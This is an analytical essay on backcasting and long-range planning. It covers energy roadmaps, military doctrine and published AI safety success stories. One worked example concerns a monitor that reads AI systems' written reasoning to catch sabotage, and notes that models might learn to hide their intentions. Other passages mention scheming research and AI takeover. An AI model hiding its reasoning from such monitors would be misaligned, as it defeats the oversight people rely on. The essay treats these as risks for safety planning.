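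The roadmap is the strongest example in the field of a complete path exposing a gap. Many people already knew that steelmaking and aviation lacked clean alternatives, but the roadmap quantified the shortfall and set a deadline for closing it. In response, sixteen countries announced 94 billion dollars for demonstration projects in September 2022. Some of that money may never be paid out, since the US Department of Energy cancelled 3.7 billion dollars of such awards in May 2025. It is also unclear how much governments would have offered without the roadmap, because many of them had already promised in 2015 to double their spending on clean energy research.

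The agency revised the roadmap in September 2023. It cut the share of 2050 reductions that depended on technologies not yet on the market from almost half to about 35 percent, and credited rapid progress, such as the first commercial sodium-ion batteries. But the new roadmap also relied less on some immature technologies, so the drop reflects both technical progress and a change in the plan.

The milestones for 2030 show where the agency changed its mind:

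| Milestone for 2030 | 2021 roadmap | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Low-emission hydrogen | 150 million tonnes | 70 million tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide captured | About 1.7 billion tonnes | About 1 billion tonnes |
| Electric share of car sales | 60 percent | About two thirds |
| Solar power added in the year | 630 gigawatts | About 800 gigawatts |

Solar power had grown faster than planned. The world added well over 400 gigawatts in 2024, six years before the original milestone was due. Hydrogen and carbon capture had fallen far behind, and the world still made less than a million tonnes of low-emission hydrogen in 2024. The world missed other milestones outright. The roadmap called for no approvals of new coal plants without carbon capture after 2021, but China alone approved more than 100 gigawatts in 2022, according to the research groups Global Energy Monitor and CREA. It also called for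 sales of new fossil-fuel boilers to end by 2025, but sales continue.

The agency did learn about the path. It cut hydrogen from 150 million tonnes to less than half that and relied more on what was working, when it could have kept the original figure and called for more effort.

The target date stayed at 2050, so whenever one technology fell short, the missing cuts had to come from another technology or from later years. Energy emissions were about 36 billion tonnes in 2021, and reaching zero by 2050 in a straight line would have meant cutting about 1.2 billion tonnes a year. By 2024 emissions had risen to nearly 38 billion tonnes, which raised the required cut to almost 1.5 billion tonnes a year. A model can keep producing such paths while they remain physically possible, which may be long after most people have stopped believing in them.

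The agency did change how much warming it expected if the goal was met. In 2021 it said the pathway gave an even chance that warming would never exceed 1.5°C. In the 2023 version, warming peaked just below 1.6°C before falling, and in the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2025 it peaked at about 1.65°C.

Keeping the date was defensible because many governments had adopted it as a target, and an adviser who drops a client's goal whenever progress is slow isn't much use. The agency also publishes scenarios based on existing policies next to the net-zero one, so readers can see the gap between them. But it did not say in 2021 what evidence would lead it to declare the goal out of reach. In Simonson and Staw's experiments, setting a limit of this kind reduced people's commitment to failing investments. Most writers of AI success stories have no second scenario from the same models to show how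 far their story is from current trends.

### How practitioners guard against a fixed path

People who run backcasting exercises have long known about anchoring, and their advice favors exploring several futures over writing one complete story. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) tells officials to explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise before backcasting, because otherwise the desired future may be today's world projected forward. Kok and colleagues (2011) combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios in workshops on Europe's fresh water, so participants could consider their plans under more than one set of outside conditions.

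van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*, compared ten projects in Africa, Europe and North America. They recommend adding elements that work in many futures, and "pathway switching", which means planning in advance how to move from one route to another. The family does this if it books a van that it can redirect to a storage unit.

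This advice comes from a selective set of cases. Organisers choose backcasting when they expect it to suit the problem and somebody will pay for it, and they usually write the reports themselves. *Backcasting supports cross sectoral collaboration and social technical innovation bundling*, for example, presents lessons from six uses of the method in food systems since 2021, gathered by the people who applied it. Projects that failed to engage participants and changed nothing are less likely to become case studies, so the average effect can't be estimated from favourable reports, however many there are.

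Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, loosen the plan further. They reviewed 118 publications on backcasting and on prefiguration, in which activists organise themselves now as they would like society to work later. In both approaches, people ask whether a future is desirable before they ask whether it is feasible. Saglietti and colleagues propose combining the two, so that people share a direction, look for parts of present life with potential for change, and experiment there.

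Working backward from a desired future is a good way to come up with options. It helps less with ranking them, because the Zealand plan and the net-zero roadmap both got their priorities from the feasibility calculation. The experiments are more useful for setting research priorities than extending the scenario, because a small trial can show that a step doesn't work.

### Backcasting for AI

*Entangled AI* (Köves, Feher and colleagues, 2024) describes a backcasting project on the future of AI in general and reports that a search of leading journals found no earlier one. The project took place in Hungary in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The 16 participants included AI developers from large companies, academics, a lawyer, a journalist and people from non-profit groups. Only one was a woman, which the researchers say reflects the field in Hungary.

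The panel met for two one-day workshops. On the first day, participants moved between small groups and wrote headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into a single vision, which the participants then revised. On the second day, groups set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked backward, choosing steps for 2050, then 2040, then 2025. Identifying the steps took about four hours. The researchers then spent about ten hours mapping how the elements affected one another.

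In the resulting vision, AI, people and nature form a network that Köves and colleagues call "entangled", a word borrowed from quantum physics. AI helps to meet basic needs and monitors environmental damage, and its workings are open to everyone. The profit motive is weaker, and people live in self-governing communities where they can be "human beings rather than human doings". The purpose of the whole system is individual well-being.

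The panel assumed that AI would be fully able to develop itself and that people would still oversee and influence its direction. The participants considered this oversight a prerequisite, and on the map it is among the conditions that affect others but that nothing else affects. For an alignment researcher, it is the main unsolved problem, and a backcast that treats it as a starting condition can't show which research would bring it about.

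There are also no steps between 2025 and 2040, the period in which the AI Futures Project set the decisive events of its first scenario. Köves and colleagues credit the method with helping participants avoid pessimistic and extreme outcomes. This may suit a discussion of what people want from AI, but someone planning research on severe risks needs to know which extreme outcomes the plan has to prevent.

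*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes the RAND workshop that added history to backcasting as an aid to imagination. The seven-hour workshop took place in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, and most already had some connection with the organisers.

Two groups each received a scenario for 2045. In "Rising Choir", there are two robots for every person, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and an AI tool gathers public opinion so billions of people can take part in decisions. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them. The groups had to imagine they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how their scenario came about, and a professional journalist interviewed them about the book.

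The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario, but the other group sketched a path. Patients with chronic illnesses would ask for AI implants as treatment, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually become enhancements. This raised the practical question of who decides which enhancements to allow, including those that would make someone better at committing crimes.

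Over lunch, historians presented case studies of machines that displaced workers, investment booms and crashes, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The afternoon discussions were broader and included redesigning institutions and regulation. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate its effect. The discussions may also have broadened because participants had already had several hours to raise their objections. The organisers suggest that future studies give the case studies to only some groups.

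Such a comparison should also check for anchoring. In the closing session, participants worried about monopolies, about boom-and-bust investment, and about displaced workers and inequality, which were the subjects of the three case studies they had just heard. The case studies may have helped them recognise real dangers, but may also have narrowed their thinking, as the example designs did in the design-fixation experiments.

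The workshop's organisers also chose not to discuss the hardest problem, existential risk from AGI. In Rising Choir, regulation and limits on development kept AI from ever becoming AGI. A planner who works backward from that scenario has no reason to ask how people would control an AGI, or what kind of regulation could stop every country from building one.

Neither exercise produced anything comparable to the energy agency's list. The agency could calculate what share of the emissions cuts each technology had to deliver because its goal was a quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its models linked each technology to that quantity. A good AI transition has no such unit, and people disagree about what it would look like. The Hungarian panel wanted power to be decentralised, the people in The Singularis let AI systems allocate their resources, and many readers would reject both futures. But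 parts of the transition are easier to define. For example, one goal could be a system for verifying an agreement that can detect a hidden data centre of a given size. Planners could work backward from that goal with precision much closer to the agency's.

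## Military planning: end states, assumptions and limits on detail

Armed forces also have to turn a broad aim into one precise enough to plan from, and their manuals describe how. Under American doctrine, officers should define the outcome first and then work out how to reach it, but they should not script each step.

### A fixed end and a loose path

Joint doctrine, which covers operations by more than one service, calls the outcome the end state, "the set of required conditions that defines achievement of the commander's objectives." The main manual is Joint Publication 5-0, whose December 2020 edition replaced one from 2017. Planning "begins with the end state in mind," according to The Lightning Press' *JP 5-0, Joint Planning (2017)*, a commercial summary of the earlier edition. "Defeat the enemy" would be a poor end state because nobody could tell when it had happened, whereas someone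 could check whether "the enemy's army is back across the river and local police can keep order."

Planners then look for decisive points, which are places, events or functions that would give them a marked advantage. A bridge might be one. If a division has to be across a river by Friday morning, the engineers must finish the bridge by Thursday night, so the trucks carrying it must leave on Wednesday. *Planning* (MCDP 5), a 1997 U.S. Marine Corps manual, calls this reverse planning and says it needs a goal that is clear and unlikely to change.

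Officers prepare for surprises with branches and sequels. A branch is an alternative for a possible event during the operation, such as the enemy destroying a bridge. A sequel is the next operation, and planners prepare different ones for victory, stalemate and defeat. Since the 2017 revision, whole contingency plans have served as branches of standing campaign plans, and each should offer several options (NDU Press, 2017). A plan built this way is more like the set of conditionals that Convergence Analysis expects of a good theory of victory than like a single dated path.

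A plan should give less detail about more distant events. The Marine Corps manual describes three modes of planning. Officers commit units and times to events that are close and fairly certain, prepare several options for later events, and mainly study the situation for the most distant ones. A battalion might know tonight's route to the metre, have two options for tomorrow, and only a rough idea of next week.

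The U.S. Army uses much the same vocabulary in FM 5-0, which it reissued in 2022. Its older manual *ADRP 5-0* (2012) lists four planning pitfalls: "attempting to forecast and dictate events too far into the future," planning in too much detail, "using the plan as a script for execution," and making planning methods too rigid. The U.S. Marine Corps wants officers to treat planning as continuous learning. In a 1957 speech, President Eisenhower repeated a saying he had heard in the Army: "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He explained that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way people planned for it.

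The next step still has to be planned in detail. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article about avoidable mistakes, criticizes units for planning in too little detail. Platoons can rely on drills, but a battalion's order has to establish where and when each company acts and what must happen before it moves. A planner applying this doctrine to AI would describe the end state carefully, work out the next year of research in detail, and leave most of the 2030s as a sketch. That is much less detail than the gate requires if a complete story means a dated scenario.

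### Finding the assumptions that carry a plan

A loose plan can still fail because of something its writers took for granted. In *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, Marshall (2011) quotes joint doctrine's distinction between facts, such as the verified position of enemy forces, and assumptions, which are suppositions. The research organisation RAND developed a five-step method for dealing with assumptions, mainly for the US Army. Dewar explains the steps in *Assumption-Based Planning*, using a dinner at a restaurant as an example.

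The planner first lists the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones, for example that a dinner guest likes seafood. The planner then identifies which assumptions are both load-bearing, meaning the plan depends on them, and vulnerable, meaning future events could plausibly overturn them. The assumption that the guest is free is load-bearing for any dinner for two, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

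For each of these assumptions, the planner chooses signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is failing. If a plan to eat on the patio assumes dry weather, a forecast of rain is a signpost. The planner then looks for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. If a plan assumes that an unreliable car will run, taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

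Suppose a company plans to have AI systems do much of its alignment research from 2028 to 2030, while monitors read the systems' written reasoning for signs of sabotage. The plan assumes that the reasoning will continue to reveal sabotage. This assumption is load-bearing because, if it fails, the company can't tell which results to trust. It is also vulnerable because the systems might learn to hide their intentions or stop reasoning in words.

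The company could test the assumption each month by secretly training a few systems to sabotage their work and counting how many the monitors catch. The signpost might be a catch rate below 90 percent for two months in a row. As a shaping action, the company could avoid training that rewards systems for concealing their reasoning. As a hedging action, it could develop a second monitor that doesn't need written reasoning.

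Suppose the second monitor takes 18 months to build, and the signpost is likely to give only six months' warning before the first monitor becomes useless. If the company waits for the signpost, it will have no working monitor for a year. It must start on the second monitor now, find an earlier signpost, or be ready to stop the work for that year. The company can set a research priority this way with only a rough plan, one doubtful assumption and two time estimates.

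Dewar recommends finding hedging actions by imagining a plausible scenario in which the assumption has collapsed. The alternative stories then start from the plan's weakest points, which takes less work than inventing several futures from scratch. He also warns that planning itself adds assumptions. A company that builds an unusual new factory in response to a competitor may start to depend on stable interest rates without noticing. Similarly, adding a verification treaty to a success story adds the assumption that inspectors will be allowed in.

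The evidence for the method comes mostly from the people who developed it. Dewar says that a typical application finds at least one or two unstated assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable. In 1987, for example, his team noticed that proposed military doctrine relied on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the planners revised the doctrine to address this. The United States kept its lead, so the case shows that the method can find an assumption and change a plan, but does not show that it prevented a failure. Dewar concedes that prevented surprises are hard to count.

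*Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* (Dewar, 2009) describes a relatively narrow role for the method, which is to test and improve existing plans. The method therefore supports the audit and gives people some reason to write a plan worth auditing.

### The dispute over working backward from effects

In the early 2000s, parts of the American military took backward reasoning much further. In effects-based operations, planners chose an effect, such as an enemy government agreeing to negotiate, and worked backward to the actions that would cause it. In the most elaborate version, they modelled the enemy as a network of political, military, economic and social systems and searched it for points where pressure would produce that effect.

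In August 2008, General James Mattis, then head of Joint Forces Command, ordered the command to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations in training and doctrine, though it had done much to promote the idea. He argued that the approach assumed a level of predictability nobody could achieve and required impossible knowledge of the enemy. He accepted that effects-based targeting could work on closed systems such as power grids.

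Defenders replied that he was blaming a sensible idea for the faults of one overcomplicated version. In *Effects-Based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009), the Air Force officers Mason Carpenter and William Andrews pointed to the 1991 Gulf War. Air planners there had focused on the effect they wanted, which was to stop Iraq's air-defence centres from functioning. This took far fewer bombs than destroying the centres and freed aircraft for other targets.

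Mattis and his critics disagreed less than it seemed. Working backward seems reliable when planners understand how an action produces its effect. An attack on an air-defence network fits this description because the network has known parts and pilots can soon tell whether it has stopped working. It is harder to plan backward from a government's decision to negotiate, because the people involved may respond to pressure by becoming more stubborn.

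In *One Piece at a Time* (2015) and later work, Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer who writes about military design, objects more fundamentally to the habit of fixing an end state and working back from it in a line of steps. In a complex conflict, acting changes the situation, including which outcomes are possible or desirable, so officers who measure progress against their original steps can complete every one and still fail.

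One reply is that doctrine already tells officers to revise their view of the problem. An older edition of the U.S. Army's *FM 5-0* asked leaders to keep the ability to "reframe and adapt" as the situation changed. This is only a partial answer, because a staff that is allowed to change an end state won't necessarily do so after months of work. A better reply is that end states help people coordinate. According to Wallin's *Rethinking Military Planning*, clear end states let subordinates make decisions without waiting for approval. Independent AI research groups might benefit in the same way from a shared aim, even if they expect to revise it.

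An end state also doesn't explain why a plan should work. Officers traditionally learn that strategy consists of ends, ways and means. Jeffrey Meiser argued in *Are Our Strategic Models Flawed?* (2017) that this formula lets people match resources to goals without much thought about cause and effect. He proposed defining strategy as a theory of success, an explanation of how the chosen actions will cause the desired result. In *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy* (2020), Frank Hoffman kept the formula and added Meiser's theory of success to it.

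Suppose a government plans to train 30 battalions by spring to hold a country's cities. The plan has an end, a way and the means, but the planners may never have asked why the soldiers would fight for a government they distrust. Proposed theories of victory for AI also need to explain why people would act as the plan requires. If a theory depends on companies pausing at a dangerous level of capability, it needs a reason they would pause, not just a date.

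### One course of action or three

Officers in most Western armies learn to write several plans before choosing one. The Swedish officer and psychologist Peter Thunholm thought this was often a waste of time. The Swedish army's method, which he describes in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (2000), had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. A staff officer had to describe at least two options for the enemy and three for his own side, each in fair detail to the end of the battle, and then score his own three against criteria.

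In Thunholm's alternative, the commander and staff first decide what they must achieve, then sketch one or preferably several ways to achieve it, and finally develop a single plan. They test the plan against at least one enemy response, ideally played by someone who did not help write it.

*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) reports two experiments comparing this method with the traditional one. Officers using the new method decided significantly faster and were more confident in their decisions. On an objective measure, plan quality did not differ on average in one experiment and was higher with the new method in the other. Thunholm's summary doesn't give the number of officers, so I can't easily tell how large a loss of quality the experiment that found no difference could have missed.

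The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of plans either, because the new method also gave the commander a larger role and allowed staff to return to earlier steps. Either change could have helped. There is also no agreed way to score a tactical plan, as Thunholm acknowledged in 2000, and nobody carried out the plans being compared.

Thunholm's *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar* reports that only 2 to 9 percent of officers said they decided at the point the method prescribed. Between 15 and 50 percent had already decided while still analysing the basic facts, so many of the alternatives in a formal comparison may have had little chance of being chosen. AI planners who write a second and third success story after choosing the first could easily produce alternatives that are just as unlikely to be chosen, and Hirt and Markman found that implausible alternatives do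 little to reduce bias.

Bryant (2005), in *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures*, reviewed similar research for the Canadian military and suggested choosing one course of action early, explicitly analyzing its assumptions, and planning how to assess whether it was working. This partly addresses the worry about anchoring, because planners who have given up the rival plans still have to look for reasons to change course.

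Thunholm also had a good reason for describing the whole course of a battle, because some actions, such as building field defences, take so long that they must start well before they are needed. A full description also helps subordinates act as the commander would want if they lose contact. But he told commanders to issue orders only for the first step and for preparations that couldn't wait. The AI Futures Project's verification programme is such a preparation.

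A 2003 exercise at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas offers some evidence on whether a single plan makes people inflexible. A brigade staff of active and retired officers used a closely related American method for about a week. When new orders forced drastic changes, the staff did not seem locked into their earlier plan, and having one basic plan appeared to make replanning smoother. They also insisted on a premortem in every round, which may have helped, as it seemed to for the cadets who made fewer errors with a shortened version. However, several of the researchers who reported on the exercise had helped develop the method, and a week gave the staff little time to become attached to a plan.

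Thunholm's thesis became the basis for the Swedish armed forces' planning method, according to the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the armed forces* (2021). Wallin notes that the armed forces use the method mainly at lower tactical levels. Decisions at those levels are urgent and commanders soon see the results, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether one plan is enough for a transition lasting years.

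### War Plan Orange

War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan, is a much longer test. Officers began work on it in about 1906 and revised it until the late 1930s, but its outline hardly changed. Japan would seize the Philippines and other American outposts, the US fleet would fight its way back across the Pacific, and a blockade would then force Japan to give in.

The planners argued for decades about the middle part of the plan. Some wanted the fleet to sail for the Philippines almost at once, while others wanted to capture a series of island bases on the way. By the mid-1930s the Navy had largely accepted the slower route. It changed the path but kept the end state, roughly as the doctrine on reverse planning would recommend.

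The plan also required a capability that the United States lacked, which was landing troops against a defended shore. Japan took over Germany's island colonies in the central Pacific in 1914, so an American fleet that needed bases there would have to capture them. Many officers doubted that such landings could succeed, because the Allies had failed badly at Gallipoli in 1915. In 1921 the Marine officer Earl Ellis worked out in detail what seizing the islands would involve. The Marine Corps then spent much of the next two decades developing methods and equipment for the landings. This may be the best historical case of a path to victory setting research priorities, although the Marines also needed a mission to justify their existence as a separate force.

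The Pacific war followed the outline of War Plan Orange surprisingly well, but many of the plan's details were wrong. Planners expected a great battle between battleships. They did not foresee how much of the blockade submarines would carry out, or that the war would end after two atomic bombs. In 1933 one Army general in the Philippines called an attempt to carry out the plan "literally an act of madness." Historians disagree about how much credit it deserves. Edward Miller, in *War Plan Orange* (1991), considers it a remarkable success that shaped the victory. Louis Morton, writing in 1959, gave more weight to its unrealistic demands and to the long dispute between the Army and Navy over defending the Philippines.

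Orange is also famous because the war happened. American staffs wrote plans for other conflicts, including one with the British Empire, but nobody cites those as proof that long-range planning works. A fair test of long-range planning would count those plans as well as Orange.

### Iraq in 2003

American planners spent more than a year preparing to invade Iraq, and their forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. But the Pentagon did not set up its office for postwar reconstruction until January 2003, two months before the invasion. Slides from August 2002 projected that only 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by the end of 2006, when the actual number was well over 100,000.

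Some people did ask before the war who would keep order in Baghdad on the first night, a question that a planner working backward from a stable Iraq would have had to face. The State Department organised working groups of Iraqis to study the country's future, and Army experts warned about the demands of an occupation. RAND's *After Saddam* (2008), by Nora Bensahel and colleagues, found that the government had done a good deal of postwar planning, but that it rested on optimistic assumptions that senior officials didn't test. Iraq therefore seems a weaker argument for writing the path all the way to the end than it first appears.

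The 2003 Iraq war plan assumed that Iraq's ministries and police would keep working. This assumption was load-bearing because the plan had few troops to replace them, and vulnerable because the government they answered to was about to fall. Widespread looting in April 2003 was a clear signpost that the assumption was failing. Keeping more military police ready nearby would have been a hedging action. A complete story could have included the sentence "Iraqi police maintain order" without revealing the problem.

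Others doubt that poor planning was the main cause. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later argued that there had been a plan to transfer power quickly to Iraqis, but the occupation authority abandoned it. Critics put more weight on that authority's decisions in May 2003 to dissolve the army and remove many members of the ruling party from their jobs. David Hendrickson and Robert Tucker argued in *Revisions in Need of Revising* (2005) that many of the difficulties came from the decision to invade and that better planning could not have removed them. If they were right, writing the full path would have been useful because it would have shown that no acceptable path existed.

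### Known tools and rehearsals

Armies plan with tools they understand fairly well. A staff officer can look up how far a truck travels on a tank of fuel and how long engineers take to build a bridge. An AI researcher planning for 2030 may not know whether a monitoring method will work on that year's systems. The researcher can still write "the monitor catches sabotage" into a plan, but with much less reason to believe it than the officer has for writing "the engineers finish the bridge".

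Military expertise also has limits. Thunholm points out that real combat is rare enough that even experienced officers are seldom experts in it, and that theories about what lets one battalion defeat another are only speculative. Militaries partly make up for this by rehearsing. Between the world wars, the US Navy played well over a hundred campaign games, mostly with Japan as the imagined enemy, and held 21 large fleet exercises. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said the games had covered everything that happened in the Pacific war except the kamikaze attacks.

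Rehearsals help only if people act on them. In a 1932 exercise, Admiral Harry Yarnell's aircraft carriers surprised Pearl Harbor on a Sunday morning, and Japan still surprised the base the same way almost ten years later. The United States lost ships at Pearl Harbor, then lost the Philippines, and won the war under a revised plan, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to revise the plan.

Some steps in an AI success story can be rehearsed. A company can practise withdrawing a model from every customer within an hour, and two governments can test whether inspectors find chips that the hosts have hidden in a data centre. Military-style planning works best for steps like these, because a failed drill does little harm and shows the planners what to fix.

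## Published AI success stories compared

The earliest AI success stories were labels with a few sentences each, while later ones are lists of tasks that a company could start on. Seven of the best known appeared between 2019 and 2025. Because they are public, anyone can check which gaps the writers found themselves and which ones readers pointed out.

### The early stories

In *AI Safety Success Stories* (2019), the independent researcher Wei Dai collected five stories he had heard from people in the field. In the most ambitious, an AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. In another, people use a limited AI for one decisive act, after which it waits for instructions. In a third, an AI serves its own users and stays competitive with rival AIs. In a fourth, the great powers limit AI development while modest, safe systems cure diseases. In the last, an AI research assistant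 helps a leading project with its safety work or extends its lead, helping to bring about one of the other stories.

Dai rated the stories on seven features, such as how hard the safety problems are and whether the story needs strong global coordination. Each story is demanding on at least one of them. The story in which AI competes on behalf of its users needs neither a lead over rivals nor global coordination, but it is the only one of the five that can't tolerate safety measures that make the AI less capable. A planner can learn these requirements from a small table without writing out any of the stories.

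Dai mainly wanted to make people's aims clearer, because two researchers who both want "safe AI" may be working towards different futures. Readers disagreed about whether the stories could also rank research. One thought the field was so young that most technical work would help with most of the stories. Dai replied that some work, such as designing AIs that only answer questions, seemed useful mainly for the story with one decisive act. If the reader was right, choosing a story would have changed few priorities in 2019, and requiring one before research could begin would have caused delay with little benefit.

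*What success looks like* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and four co-authors, has six scenarios of a few paragraphs each. In one, alignment turns out to be easy. In another, a stock market crash caused by an AI leads to strict regulation. The writers thought most of their scenarios were unlikely, including these two, but considered the crash more likely than easy alignment. They also listed "catalysts" that would help each scenario come about. Red teams, which look for ways a system can fail, appear on three of the six lists, and no other catalyst appears on more than two. Counting appearances this way is a rough method of finding steps that several routes share, but it gives unlikely scenarios the same weight as likely ones.

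Readers soon found gaps. One pointed out that in the scenario with easy alignment, nothing stops a bad actor from building the first powerful system, and well-meaning developers might have no idea what to do with theirs. The writers agreed, and said they had left such problems out to keep the post short. When another reader asked how stable these successes would be, one of the writers replied that he couldn't see a realistic scenario that felt more stable than the situation with nuclear weapons today. This is a serious admission about a set of success stories, and he made it only when asked.

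Holden Karnofsky took a different approach in 2022, called nearcasting. He asked what people should do if very powerful AI arrived soon, in a world much like the present one. In his scenario, a fictional company called Magma believes it could build such a system within about a year, and a fictional organisation monitors AI projects and sets standards for them. Nearcasting avoids having to invent the institutions of 2045, but its stories go out of date quickly. Karnofsky declined to give a single probability of an AI takeover in his scenario, but wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put it below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He published "Success without dignity" in 2023.

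### Theories of victory and the missing precedents

Convergence Analysis set a much higher standard for success in 2024. It wants an end state that could be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years and that keeps people's options open, so a stable dictatorship wouldn't count. None of its three theories of victory clearly meets this standard. An indefinite moratorium would require unprecedented cooperation between countries. Defensive acceleration depends on knowing in advance which technologies will mainly help defenders, and people often don't know this. The "AI Leviathan", a powerful AI system or agency that enforces safety, could make its designers' mistakes permanent, and the group concedes that nobody has settled who should build it or whose interests it should serve.

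Stating the end state precisely helped one reader find a gap in moratorium proposals. Most people who support a moratorium talk about controlling data centres, which the reader thought might be enough for 10 or 20 years. But the reader pointed out that as software improves, a laptop may be able to run a dangerous model, so an indefinite moratorium would eventually have to cover personal computers too. A goal that didn't specify how long the moratorium should last would have hidden this gap.

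Writing the argument down also makes mistakes easier to catch. Convergence Analysis suggests that a Leviathan isn't worth building if the first very powerful AI is more likely to have harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of having harmful goals and the moratorium has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. This rule would reject the Leviathan, but the right comparison is between the 30 percent chance of harmful goals and the 80 percent chance that the moratorium fails. On these numbers, the Leviathan looks better unless its other dangers, such as permanent mistakes, are very large.

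One reader rejected the whole approach, arguing that military theories of victory come from studying what failed in past wars, and that for AI there is nothing to study. Convergence Analysis had used nuclear weapons as its precedent. In 1945, Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Albert Einstein argued for a world government, and the physicist Niels Bohr tried to interest Roosevelt and Churchill in cooperating with the Soviet Union. None of these ideas was carried through, and Convergence Analysis itself doesn't think that mutual deterrence has made the world secure, so its best precedent includes no theory of victory that succeeded.

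This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know which theory will work, but theories are still worth writing because failures are informative too. The same reader noted that Soviet spies at Los Alamos had helped to end the American monopoly. The reply was that Russell was relying on coercion, not secrecy, and that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb. But a thief with enough computers can run a copied AI model at once, so the nuclear case makes security look more urgent for AI. Many individual steps have precedents, even though the transition as a whole has none. Similarly, the officers who started War Plan Orange had never fought Japan across the Pacific, but they knew how far their ships could sail.

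### Seven stories side by side

The three most recent stories focus more on the work people have to do. *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024) lists what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would need to get done. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan followed in January 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith began the essay series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" that same year.

| Story | End state | Time span | Detail | Probabilities | Work ranked higher | Gaps admitted |
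|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai (2019) | Five, from an AI that rules the world to a long pause | None | A few sentences each | None | None | Ratings are subjective |
| *What success looks like* (2022) | Six, with no common end | Mostly the 2020s to the 2040s | A few paragraphs each | In words, mostly "unlikely" | None, but lists catalysts | Many counterarguments left out |
| Karnofsky (2022–23) | No AI takeover | Starts about a year before powerful AI | Fictional actors, few dates | Takeover between 10 and 90 percent | Supervision, testing, monitoring standards | Depends on many good choices |
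| Convergence Analysis (2024) | Negligible risk for centuries or longer | Indefinite | Three sketches | None | Work that serves several strategies | Who builds and controls the enforcer |
| Bowman (2024) | Legitimate institutions make the big decisions | Probably this decade | 25 goals in three phases | None | Evaluations, security, safety cases | No trusted outside judge |
| Hobbhahn (2025) | No theft, and no scheming by the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research | A few years | Two layers of research | None for the plan | Security, monitoring, research on scheming | Inconsistent in places |
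| Carlsmith (from 2025) | Safe access to the main benefits of superintelligence | None | Problem broken into parts | None | Alignment research by AI that people can check | Still "disturbingly vague" |

The end states differ so much that one writer would consider another's success incomplete. Carlsmith explicitly doesn't require permanent safety, or even safety for the first few decades, because he mainly wants people to get safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next. Convergence Analysis would count that as an intermediate stage. A funder who asks whether a project "leads to success" could therefore get different answers from people who agree on the facts.

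Only Karnofsky estimated the probability of the outcome, and his range is too wide to help rank anything. Without probabilities, a reader can't do the kind of calculation that ranked security above an international agreement once a second route was included. Later work is more explicit about the conditions. Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to D vary with the amount of political will, and *AI 2040* is far more detailed than any of these seven stories.

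### Bowman's three phases

Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote his list. He stresses that the views are his own and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He divides the phases by how capable the best models are, and the dividing line is transformative AI, which could replace people in any remote job, including AI research. He assumes it will probably arrive this decade if it is possible, and that much more capable systems could follow within months or a few years.

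The preparation phase, before transformative AI, includes 19 of the 25 goals. Some are technical, such as making early transformative AI reliable enough to do useful research and building safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to cause serious harm. Others concern the company, which must protect its models from all but the most sophisticated government attackers and be ready to stop development if it can't make a system safe. Bowman also includes staying close to the frontier of AI capabilities, which he calls perhaps the top priority of this phase, subject to safety constraints.

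In the middle phase, AI systems do much of the safety research, which Bowman calls making the AI "do our homework". Before the phase ends, the company must be able to defend its models against the most advanced states, perhaps by cutting its computers off from outside networks. It must also have completely solved the core problems of alignment, or something nearly as hard, such as building systems that reliably accept correction. These goals conflict. Bowman expects the security measures to make work much harder for most human researchers, just when the company needs people to check what the AIs produce.

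The last phase begins when companies start to use broadly superhuman systems for high-stakes work, and it has no goals. Events would be moving too fast for the company to recover from a major error, and automated researchers would be better at any remaining safety work. Bowman hopes that by then the company can hand its biggest decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy, some of which may not exist yet, so his story stops at the handover. It still sets priorities for a large research programme. A story that had to be complete in the gate's sense could not have done so until somebody had described those institutions.

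Bowman works backward most clearly when something takes a long time to prepare. Anthropic sorts models into safety levels, and higher levels require more protection. Bowman wants good tests for level 4 by the time a model reaches level 3, and for level 5 by the time one reaches level 4. People need many attempts to get a test right, so if they started only when a level 5 model arrived, the level 5 tests wouldn't be ready in time. The family's letter to the landlord follows the same reasoning.

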